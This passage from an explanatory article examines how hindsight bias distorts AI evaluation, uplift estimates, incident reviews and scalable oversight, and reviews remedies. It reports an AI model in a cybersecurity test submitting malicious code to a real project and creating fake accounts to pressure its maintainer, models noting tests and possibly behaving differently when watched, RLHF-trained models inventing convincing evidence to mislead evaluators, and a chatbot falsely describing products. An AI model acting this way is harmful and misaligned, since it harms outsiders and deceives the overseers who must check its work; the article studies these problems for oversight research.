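The reanalysis also found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR calculates a task's time from the successful attempts, but on its two sets of longer tasks only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Some failures may have had nothing to do with difficulty, but leaving them all out makes hard tasks look shorter. People who label a task after reading its fix can make the same mistake, because the fix comes from someone who succeeded. OpenAI acknowledged that its labels assume an engineer who can work out the solution, and expected a typical engineer to fail sometimes.

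### Newer ways to measure or infer human times

The most direct method is to time people who haven't seen the answer. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues did this in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) for most of the 753 search and programming tasks in HST-Bench. At least three people worked independently on each task. They read the question, started a stopwatch and tried to solve it quickly without help from a language model.

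This removes the counterfactual judgement, since nobody has to imagine how long the search would take. But the researchers kept only times for correct answers, so their averages may also be too short. Because of the cost, they didn't time the 79 hardest programming tasks and instead used published estimates, which they checked by having people attempt eight of the tasks. So even a study designed around human times relied on estimates for its longest programming tasks, although no task in the set took more than an hour on average.

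Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer human times from the successes and failures of AI models. Their method first gives each task a difficulty score, *b*, which is high if only the strongest models can do it. It then converts this score into human time:

log(human time) = slope × *b* + intercept

Liu and colleagues set the slope and intercept using METR's 170 original tasks. On those tasks, the difficulty score accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human completion time, and each extra point of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. With this method, nobody needs to estimate how long a new benchmark's tasks take. Using it, they found that the time horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months.

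An AI model's failure on a task doesn't depend on whether a reviewer finds the solution obvious, so the difficulty scores are free of hindsight bias. The conversion into minutes is less reliable because it carries over any errors in METR's human times and assumes that tasks that are hard for AI are also hard for people. Liu and colleagues also checked their predictions for SWE-bench Verified against the developers' labels, but this is a weak test if those labels underestimate how long the tasks take.

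In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, longer tasks are steadily harder. An AI system's results therefore can't show whether a task would take a person 4 minutes or 30. This is almost exactly the doubt about SWE-bench Verified's easiest tasks, and it can be settled only by timing people.

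It is cheaper to ask a language model to estimate how long a task would take a person, as in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a study of machine-learning tasks. Like the AI judge in Jiang's study, such a model may have seen the answers during training, so its estimates would be worth checking against measured human times on tasks that appeared after its training data ended.

### Would people have found it anyway?

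Hindsight may matter more in estimates of danger, which can't be measured by timing a task. Some AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. Several depend on a counterfactual judgement. Anthropic, for instance, has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

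An expert judging whether a model's output is novel is in much the same position as a patent examiner. The expert reads a finished plan, recognises each part from the literature and may conclude that any specialist would have combined them. If experts on dangerous technology react as Mandel's mock jurors did, they will sometimes call a model's contribution routine when it isn't.

Before any harm occurs, hindsight bias would therefore make a model look safer than it is. After an accident, it makes the danger look like something everybody should have seen, as in the flood experiment. An organisation could underrate a model's contribution when it approves the model, then blame its evaluators for missing a risk that now seems obvious.

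Other thresholds depend on *uplift*, how much better people do a task with an AI's help than with the resources they would otherwise have. Experts often judge this by checking whether the information in an AI's answer is already public. Suppose a harmless but difficult project needs ten pieces of information, all of them public, and a beginner has a 90% chance of finding each one. The beginner will find all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If an AI supplies the complete list, that rises to 100%. An expert who looks up the ten items will find them all and may conclude that the AI added nothing. But the expert's search was easier than the beginner's would have been, because the AI's answer had already shown the expert what to look for.

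Reading the output can also lead experts to overestimate uplift, because clear, accurate instructions look useful even if a beginner would misread them or lack the practical skill to follow them. Hindsight bias has the opposite effect, and an expert's opinion alone doesn't show which error is larger.

### Why random assignment avoids the problem

A randomised trial doesn't ask anybody what people could have done without the AI. It measures it. Researchers randomly give some participants an AI system, give the others only ordinary resources, and set everyone the same tasks:

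Uplift = success rate with the AI − success rate without it

The group without the AI serves as a foresight group, except that its members attempt the task instead of guessing how others would do. As long as the researchers set the criteria for success in advance, it doesn't matter how obvious the AI's advice looks to an expert afterwards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. An expert who had only read the models' answers could easily have predicted a larger effect, because an answer doesn't show what happens when a beginner tries to use it.

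The result doesn't prove that the uplift was zero, because a trial of this size could have missed a smaller but still worrying effect. If half the novices had AI help and 10% of the others completed the tasks, the AI would have had to raise the success rate to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The models are also more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

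Trials of this kind can't easily test help with novel weapons, either. The relevant users would be specialists, who are few, and no responsible researcher would have them try to make something dangerous to see whether it worked, so evaluators still depend on expert judgement for that threshold.

In ordinary research, trials are easier to run. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 for eight hours of active human time. Their task was to reduce the running time of a program that fine-tunes an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

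Both groups had an AI, so the pilot measured the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total uplift from AI. Researchers who already use AI every day may find it hard to work normally without it, so comparing two models may be more realistic. With either comparison, the estimate doesn't depend on a researcher reading the finished program and judging in hindsight how long it would have taken to write.

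### What could the testers have foreseen?

Incident reviewers judge what else could have happened when they already know what did, which is when hindsight bias should be strongest. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

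Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) that the model had internet access during the test and that its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Evaluators can have good reasons for such settings, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do and some tasks need the internet. But the settings look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what followed. Whether the combination should have worried the testers depends on what they knew in July. A reviewer would need to know how many earlier tests had used the same settings without trouble, how this model had behaved in them, and whether anybody had warned of an attack on an outsider.

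The institute also replayed the scenario, which is valuable because an incident happens only once and people are good at finding a cause for it afterwards. In the replays, telling the model that the target was a real person and had nothing to do with the test did not lower the rate of attacks. This counts against the natural explanation that the model didn't realise its target was real. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. A reviewer who had read only the record of the incident might have recommended a clearer warning in the instructions, but the replays suggest this would not have worked.

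The replays help estimate how likely the model was to attack, but they still can't show what was foreseeable, because nobody had their results before the test. Jurors in the flood experiment had to make a similar distinction between how high a risk was and how high it should have seemed. Reviewers who cite attack rates from October as proof that the testers were careless in July are holding them responsible for information they did not have, which is fair only if the testers should have run the replays first.

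### When nothing bad happens

A harmless outcome can distort judgement in the other direction. People who know that the attack on the software project did no damage may conclude that the risk was small, even though one harmless attack is weak evidence of safety. This would be outcome bias, as in Baron and Hershey's experiment on surgery.

To estimate the risk, a reviewer also has to find out why no harm occurred. If a maintainer caught the code through a routine check that would catch most such attempts, the outcome is partly evidence that the defences work. If the maintainer happened to look at the right file that day, the next attack could easily succeed. A table of incidents would list both cases as "no harm".

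Later tests can also be falsely reassuring. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs more often stated that the scenario was a test. The models may have become safer, or they may have behaved differently because they detected the test. A low attack rate is weaker evidence of how a model will act elsewhere if the model detected the test.

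METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how to assess a warning separately from the outcome. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, which had access to extensive private company data, reviewed the models Anthropic had on July 15. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

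Developers choose an early-warning threshold so that a model will cross it while the danger is still small. If the warning is correct, they should therefore expect a few months without a catastrophe afterwards. By the time METR published this in November, everybody knew that no catastrophe had followed, and hindsight could easily have led them to conclude that the models couldn't have crossed the threshold or that Anthropic had set it too low.

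## What could it do to scalable oversight?

People who oversee an AI system usually can't check every answer thoroughly, so they choose which ones to check. Hindsight bias could distort that choice. An overseer who has just read a fluent answer may think the problem was easier than it was, conclude that the AI probably got it right, and skip a check that would have found a mistake.

Researchers have studied parts of this sequence separately, but nobody appears to have tested all of it on people overseeing AI.

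### From a fluent answer to less checking

| Link in the sequence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reading the answer makes the problem seem easier | Measured, but with puzzles and inventions rather than AI work |
| An easier-looking problem makes the answer seem more likely to be right | Inferred, with weak support from a small survey |
| An answer that seems right gets less checking | Reported by users, with some evidence against it |

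In experiments, seeing the solution made anagrams and an insight puzzle look easier, and inventions look more obvious. Because these tasks are so different, the effect probably persists when the solution comes from an AI.

Overseers can reasonably trust an answer more when the problem is easy, because AI systems make more mistakes on harder problems. This reasoning goes wrong only if the problem looks easy because the overseer has read the answer. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a survey repeated three times, found that people were less confident in AI answers to difficult problems than to simple ones. In the first round, only 15.8% thought all the AI's results on difficult problems were correct. But no round had more than 32 responses on these problems, and the survey compared different problems, not the same problem with and without its answer.

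Many people say they check less when an answer looks right. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, and 51% said they did so selectively. One explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". However, people don't always know their own habits. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 20% of a set of easy tasks, but people who had the option used it for 38%. Those who say they always verify answers may also be overstating how often they do.

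*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) comes closest to describing the whole sequence. It concludes from several studies that instant, fluent AI answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to monitor their work, so people accept answers they would otherwise have checked. Novices seem especially prone to this. But the review summarises a varied literature and doesn't test the sequence.

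Some evidence suggests that an easy-looking problem could lead to more checking. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking* (2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 tasks they had done with AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but those with more confidence in themselves, or in their ability to evaluate the AI's output, reported more. A fluent answer could raise both kinds of confidence. Overseers will probably check less if it makes them trust the AI, but may check more if it makes them feel able to follow the solution.

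Recognising that a problem is hard doesn't guarantee a good check either. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), fewer participants thought they could prove an answer correct as the problems became more complex. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate several AI systems over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and missed well-written errors. Correcting an overseer's impression of difficulty would therefore help only if the overseer also had the time and skill to check hard answers.

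### How many errors could get through?

Suppose an AI answers 100 hard problems and gets 20 of them wrong. An overseer reads the answers, rates each problem as easy or hard, and checks only the answers to problems rated hard. If errors are equally common in both groups, then on average:

Unchecked errors = number of problems rated easy × 0.20

An overseer who rates 23 problems as easy leaves 4.6 errors unchecked, compared with 10.8 for one who rates 54 as easy. The 23 and 54 are the foresight and hindsight percentages from Mandel's fishing-lure study, not measurements of AI overseers.

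The extra errors would matter more if developers trained the next model on the approved answers. If the overseer finds every error in the answers they check, about 5% of the approved answers are wrong in the first case and 12% in the second.

Errors probably aren't equally common in both groups, because overseers have some idea of which problems are hard. Suppose only 5% of the answers to the first 23 problems are wrong. Those answers contain about 1.2 errors, and the other 77 contain about 18.8. If hindsight then moves 31 of those 77 problems into the easy group at random, overseers miss about 7.6 more errors, compared with 6.2 in the original example. The total missed is lower (8.7 instead of 10.8), but hindsight does more damage because it disrupts sorting that was working.

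Hindsight bias does less damage when checks are unreliable. An overseer who finds only half the errors in the answers they check would miss 12.3 errors if 23 problems were rated easy and 15.4 if 54 were. The difference of 3.1 is half what it would be if checks found every error, because unreliable checks would have caught fewer of the errors in the skipped answers.

The harm from hindsight bias also depends on how the overseer decides when to stop checking. A team with time to check exactly 46 answers would choose the problems that looked hardest. If reading the answers made every problem look easier by the same amount, the team would choose the same 46, and the bias would do no harm. But if reading the answers made the team worse at telling which problems were harder, as happened in Kelley and Jacoby's anagram experiments, the team would check some easier problems in place of harder ones.

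### Do people overestimate themselves after using AI?

If AI help makes people too confident in their results, people have less reason to check those results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They got 12.98 right on average, about three more than people in an earlier study without AI. But they thought they had got 16.50 right, so they estimated about half as many mistakes as they had made.

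People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. They often pasted the question in and accepted the answer without checking it.

The team published its findings in a journal in 2025, along with a second experiment. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 452 people took the test with or without AI and could earn a bonus for estimating their score correctly. The AI group still overestimated. Participants were also highly confident whether or not a particular answer was right, which is a serious problem for oversight. People who are overconfident by the same amount on every answer can still check the ones they feel least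 sure of, but this doesn't help if they feel as sure of their wrong answers as their right ones.

Hindsight bias may not be why participants overestimated their scores. They estimated their own scores, not the difficulty of the questions, and people often overestimate their scores without AI too. They may also have overrated ChatGPT. On average, they guessed that it would solve 16.54 questions on its own, almost exactly the score they later gave themselves. Current models would probably answer far more of these questions correctly than the 2024 version of ChatGPT did, which would shrink the gap between estimated and actual scores without making anyone better at judging answers.

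Overseers also need to recognise when they can't judge an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but rarely did after receiving AI advice, most of which was wrong. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without the advice, got fewer right, and were about two and a half times as confident. Paying for accuracy partly corrected this, although participants in the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues still overestimated their performance when offered a bonus. It may be easier to withhold an answer one doubts than to estimate how many of one's answers are wrong.

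Research on students is closer to hindsight bias, because reading a solution can make people feel able to produce it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model and didn't notice that they later did worse in an exam without it. Fernandes and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment, in which students did 48% better in maths while using ChatGPT but 17% worse than a comparison group in the exam. An overseer who has read hundreds of AI solutions might similarly overrate their ability to spot a bad one.

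### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve answers that merely look right, this training rewards the model for producing such answers.

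Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

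| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the training. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, up from 540) and tried slightly more tests. Reduced checking due to hindsight therefore can't explain these results.

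Fluency doesn't fully explain them either. On the story questions, the trained models gave more coherent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. But their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests, which many of the faulty programs passed. An overseer can therefore misjudge answers that look difficult as well as ones that look easy.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they corrected these faults, switched to a newer language model and repeated the training with the general reward,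 accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or correct the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerated the effect. The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of the effect of ordinary RLHF.

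The flawed version is still relevant to oversight, because a reward model that can't see the story is like an overseer who approves arguments without checking them against the facts. If hindsight led overseers to check less, their feedback would become more like that reward model's. However, when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used the newer model with the story still missing, accuracy no longer fell during training, though it barely rose above chance. So a lack of checking does not always make answers more misleading, but it can prevent a model from learning to give correct ones.

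### Do AI graders avoid the problem?

Developers increasingly use AI systems to grade other systems' answers, and one might hope that these graders would be free of a human bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 biases, using invented business decisions. Each test had two nearly identical versions, one of which contained the detail expected to trigger the bias. In its simplest form, the score is:

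Bias score = (answer in one version − answer in the other) / the larger of the two answers

If a model gave 60% in one version and 40% in the other, its score would be 20/60, or 0.33, which was also the average score for hindsight bias. Individual models ranged from 0.12 to 0.53, while a program that answered at random scored 0.01. The model with the lowest score was also the smallest, and it often failed to choose an answer, so its low score isn't good evidence that it is less biased. Across the 30 biases, more capable models were not clearly less biased. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results show that language models can have the bias but don't show how strong it is in current models.

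Hiding the solution from an AI grader may not be enough if the grader learned it in training, as the judge in Jiang's study may have. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests 15 models for this problem. For instance, a model asked for trading ideas as if it were September 2008 may use training data about the following months. Research that *HindsightBench* cites found that AI trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by half on dates after their training data ended.

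Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't seem to work either. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions mentioned the person's race and gender and others didn't, so the researchers could see exactly what each model decided without the information. This is impossible with a person who already has it.

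When prompts included a person's race and gender, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blinded answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Asking it to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender increased the difference to 9.24. For the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same instruction increased the difference from 1.34 to 5.46. The instruction reduced some of the differences in how the models treated racial groups, but it moved their answers overall further from the blinded ones.

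Christian and Mazor gave models a tool for consulting a fresh copy of themselves that had never seen the information, and asked the models what they would have decided without it. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. When the models consulted the copy, they mostly adopted its answer. The researchers compare the models' difficulty ignoring the information to hindsight bias but did not test hindsight bias itself. If the comparison holds, graders could ask a fresh copy that hasn't seen the solution how hard the problem looks. Its answer would still be an AI's opinion, and wouldn't show how long a person would need to solve the problem.

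### When hindsight improves feedback

Knowing what happened later can also improve oversight. In RLHF, people usually rate an answer right after reading it, when they can only guess how useful it will be. The answer itself can influence that guess, so training may reward answers that seem more useful than they are.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with chatbots that give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see each television's features. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the televisions had 8K, which would please the customer until the television arrived.

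RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It delays the rating until the rater has seen a simulated outcome:

1. A user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K.
3. A rater who knows the outcomes compares two such interactions and chooses the better one.
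4. Training pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer that raters preferred.

The two kinds of rating rest on different beliefs about the result:

Immediate rating = expected benefit, judged by what the chatbot led the user to believe

Hindsight rating = expected benefit, judged by an outcome simulated independently of the chatbot's claims

The simulation can make mistakes, but the chatbot can't change them by misleading the user, so its training no longer rewards false claims about the products.

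A language model played the part of both users and raters during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting shopping chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
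| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that doesn't meet their requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 gets 0.8. The regret rate reflects whether buyers chose to return what they bought.

People's immediate satisfaction ratings were about equal for both chatbots, so they didn't reveal the difference. Outcome bias might explain part of the later gap in satisfaction, but it can't explain the gap in true utility, which depends on the purchase, not on anyone's opinion of the chatbot.

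These results don't conflict with the evidence on hindsight bias, because the participants judged how well the advice had served them without having to say whether they could have predicted the outcome. The setting also suits the method unusually well, because the chatbot could see the products' features and the outcome showed whether it had described them truthfully. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

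When results depend heavily on luck, raters who judge by results will sometimes mark down good advice. This matters less in training than in a court trial, because the errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Advice that works 90% of the time will get better ratings on average than advice that works 60% of the time.

Rare disasters are harder to handle. If an action has a 1% chance of causing one, there is about a 61% chance that 50 simulated outcomes will include none (0.99⁵⁰). In that case, raters would see 50 successes and reward the action. When disasters are rare, raters would do better to judge the risk directly than to rely on simulated outcomes.

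### Which tasks should use later information?

Overseers should use later information when judging whether something is true or worked, and exclude it when judging how things looked before that information was available.

| Question for the overseer | What to do with later information |
|---|---|
| Is this proof or program correct? | Use it, including test results and known solutions |
| Did the advice help the user? | Use it, preferably over many cases |
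| How hard was the problem, and how new is the solution? | Exclude the solution |
| Was this decision reasonable when somebody made it? | Exclude the outcome, unless it reveals something the decision-maker knew or should have known |
| How much checking does this answer need? | Let the answer increase the amount, but rarely reduce it |

Deciding how much to check is the hardest case, because an overseer can learn something useful from the answer. A contradiction or an unexplained step is a good reason to check more closely. Wrong answers can also come with smooth explanations, so a smooth explanation is a poor reason to check less. The overseer could set a minimum amount of checking based on how hard the problem looked before they saw the answer, how much harm an error would do, and how often the AI has been wrong on similar problems. Independent evidence for the answer, such as a computer-verified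 proof, may still justify less checking.

### Experiments with non-expert overseers

Researchers can study scalable oversight by having non-experts supervise a model on tasks that are too hard for the non-experts but whose answers the researchers know. These experiments could also show whether hindsight bias leads people to check the model's work less, but the usual design may hide the effect.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty studies used novices, and twenty used a sequential procedure, in which people typically decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice. This lets researchers count how often people abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and how often they keep a wrong answer when the AI was right.

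An overseer who has already worked on a problem may be less prone to hindsight bias, as Hom and Ciaramitaro found with anagrams. Outside the laboratory, many overseers see the problem and the AI's answer together. If the bias is stronger when they do, experiments in which participants answer first will make oversight look safer than it is. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to answer first or to see the AI's answer immediately.

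Overseers may miss an error because the problem looked easy, because the argument persuaded them, or because they lacked the knowledge to find it even after checking carefully. A count of missed errors can't separate these causes, so researchers would also need to record how hard each problem seemed, how likely the answer seemed to be right, and how long the overseer spent checking it.

A stricter test would prevent the answer from persuading the overseers. Researchers could show half the overseers a problem with a correct solution and the other half only the problem. Both groups would then decide how much time a colleague should spend checking a different AI's answer, which neither group had seen. If those who knew the solution assigned less time, the answer's style could not be the reason. They might still reasonably assign less time because they expected the colleague to check faster with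 the solution, so the researchers would have to tell both groups that the colleague would not receive the solution.

Hindsight bias can also affect researchers. A researcher who knows where a program's errors are may expect non-experts to find most of them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, experienced programmers accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs even when the model that wrote them had not yet been through RLHF, although they had ten minutes for each program and earned more for correct judgements.

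## Which remedies reduce the bias, and can AI evaluators use them?

The best-supported remedy is to ask people who haven't seen the solution. When everyone available already knows the answer, the remaining remedies are much less reliable. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) reports that a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found no significant effect from attempts to reduce the bias. Gordon compares hindsight to an optical illusion, because people who have seen how the evidence leads to an outcome can't "unsee" the connection, even if they know it is illusory.

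### Hiding the outcome or the solution

A court can split a trial in two, which lawyers call bifurcation. Jurors first hear about the defendant's conduct and decide on liability. They hear about the damage only if they find the defendant liable.

Groebe tested this with the flood case. The Jury Expert reports that 54% of mock jurors in a separated trial decided against the city, compared with 95% of those who read a full account of the damage and 41% of participants in foresight. Splitting the trial removed about three-quarters of the 54-point gap between the full-account and foresight groups. The remaining 13 points were not statistically significant, so Groebe concluded that splitting the trial had eliminated the bias, but the difference could still be real.

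The jurors in the separated trial still knew that a flood had led to the lawsuit, but not how bad it had been. Estimates of the chance of a flood did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the procedure seems to have changed how much people blamed the city, not how likely they thought a flood was. The result is therefore good evidence that separating the trial reduces outcome bias, but weaker evidence that it reduces hindsight bias.

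Groebe cites two earlier studies in which defendants also did better in separated trials. Conklin calls the evidence mixed and sees practical obstacles. Jurors can guess that somebody was hurt, since there would otherwise be no trial, and they may see the plaintiff in a wheelchair. Some witnesses would have to testify twice.

Evaluators of AI can hide the outcome from reviewers more easily than courts can, because a mathematical problem doesn't show whether anyone has solved it. They can ask one group to rate the problem's difficulty and another to check the solution. But reviewers hired by an AI company to rate difficulty may assume that an AI has solved every problem on the list. Including some unsolved problems, and telling the reviewers so, would give them less reason to assume this.

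Some forensic laboratories reveal information in stages. A fingerprint examiner records the features of a smudged print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's clear print, because the clear print could suggest what to look for. The examiner can revise these notes later but must mark any changes. Conklin cites research that found hindsight bias in the conclusions of fingerprint and DNA experts, so laboratories have reason to take this precaution.

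A reviewer of an AI's proof could work the same way, estimating its difficulty in hours after reading the problem, then after one sentence about the main idea, and then after the whole proof. If the estimates were 100, 95 and 40 hours, reading the whole proof would have lowered the estimate by 55 hours, compared with 5 for the main idea. However, Salmen and colleagues found that people tend to carry forward their last answer. This could help protect the first estimate, but it would also make the shift look smaller than if separate groups gave the estimates.

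The European Patent Office doesn't hide the invention from its examiners. Instead, it uses a *problem-solution approach*, which breaks the decision into steps:

1. The examiner chooses the most promising starting point in the prior art, usually a single earlier document.
2. The examiner compares the invention with it and works out what technical problem the difference solves.
3. The examiner decides whether a skilled person facing that problem would have arrived at the invention. It isn't enough that the person *could* have.

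The problem statement must not hint at the solution. For Mandel's baseball, the problem could be worded as "how to teach pitching without a coach", but "where to mark the finger positions" would reveal the solution.

The examiner takes all three steps after reading the invention, so hindsight can affect both the choice of starting point and the wording of the problem. Mandel's mock jurors did no better when instructed on American legal frameworks, which is a reason to doubt that structure alone is enough. Evaluators can partly avoid hindsight if they have a statement of the problem that predates the solution. Erdős posed problem 1196 in 1966, so his wording can't contain a hint from the solution of 2026. For a new programming task, somebody who hasn't seen the fix should write the description.

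### Records made before the solution exists

Knowledge of a solution can't affect an estimate someone wrote down before the solution existed. Earlier notes may also help people who have since learned the answer. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues mention a small study by Davies (1987) in which people showed less hindsight bias if they could reread what they had thought beforehand. For an open problem, the equivalent would be a specialist's account of which approaches look promising and why.

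Such records can be wrong even when they are free of hindsight, like the predictions by NLP researchers and by students in the puzzle study. Evaluators therefore need to check some of the estimates against people's actual attempts.

Keeping a test's answers secret can also protect judgments of its difficulty from hindsight bias. In the First Proof exercise of February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time while others tried AI systems on them. During that time, outsiders could judge the questions without the knowledge of the answers that the mathematicians who set them already had. Organisers of a similar exercise who want to know how hard their questions are should collect estimates from outside specialists before releasing the answers.

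Specialists are expensive, so an evaluator might instead ask an AI model whose training data ended before the discovery, but its forecasts may be unreliable. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions for six models. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models also tended to predict advances too late, GPT-5.4 by an average of 9.5 months, so a panel of them could make a discovery seem more surprising than it was.

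But the models did hardly any better on events from before their training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't fully explain their poor scores. Some of the questions may have been hard to answer even in retrospect. Newer models may do better.

In the same study, GPT-5.4 picked the method behind the real advance from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the real one. Recognising a good idea in a list is much easier than producing it, so an evaluator who wants to know whether people would have found a solution should ask them to propose one.

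### Can a computer measure novelty?

Patent scholars have proposed a *network nonobviousness score*, which measures how unusual an invention's combination of technologies was when it appeared. The US Patent Office assigns patents to technology classes and has classification records for every patent granted since 1836. A computer uses these records to calculate how often earlier inventions had combined each pair of classes in a new patent, and the score is the frequency of the rarest pair.

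One example is a thermostat that learns its owner's habits. It belongs to three classes:

| Pair of technologies | How often earlier inventions combined them |
|---|---|
| Air conditioning, and control of quantities such as temperature | 0.03690 |
| Air conditioning, and transmission of digital information | 0.01116 |
| Control of quantities such as temperature, and transmission of digital information | 0.00666 |

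The thermostat's score is 0.00666. A low score means the combination was rare, which suggests the invention was less obvious. Connected thermostats are now common, but this can't change the score because the calculation uses only earlier patents.

Hindsight could still affect how an examiner classifies the new invention. The score also measures the distance between fields, not difficulty, so a trivial gadget that combines distant technologies can score higher than a brilliant improvement within a single class.

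For AI-generated proofs, a computer could search papers published before the solution and count how often they applied the proof's main technique to similar problems. The count might have shown that the first move in the solution to problem 1196 was unusual. But it would miss the difficulty of combining familiar techniques in exactly the right order. The count is better for checking a reviewer's remark that "everybody uses this method here" than for estimating how long the proof would have taken to find.

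### Showing reviewers how the problem looked to others

In experiments at Caltech, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues tested whether evaluators would judge others better if they could see some of the confusion those people had faced. Colin Camerer, an economist on the team, said that people misjudge others because "you didn't see the fog and confusion", according to Caltech.

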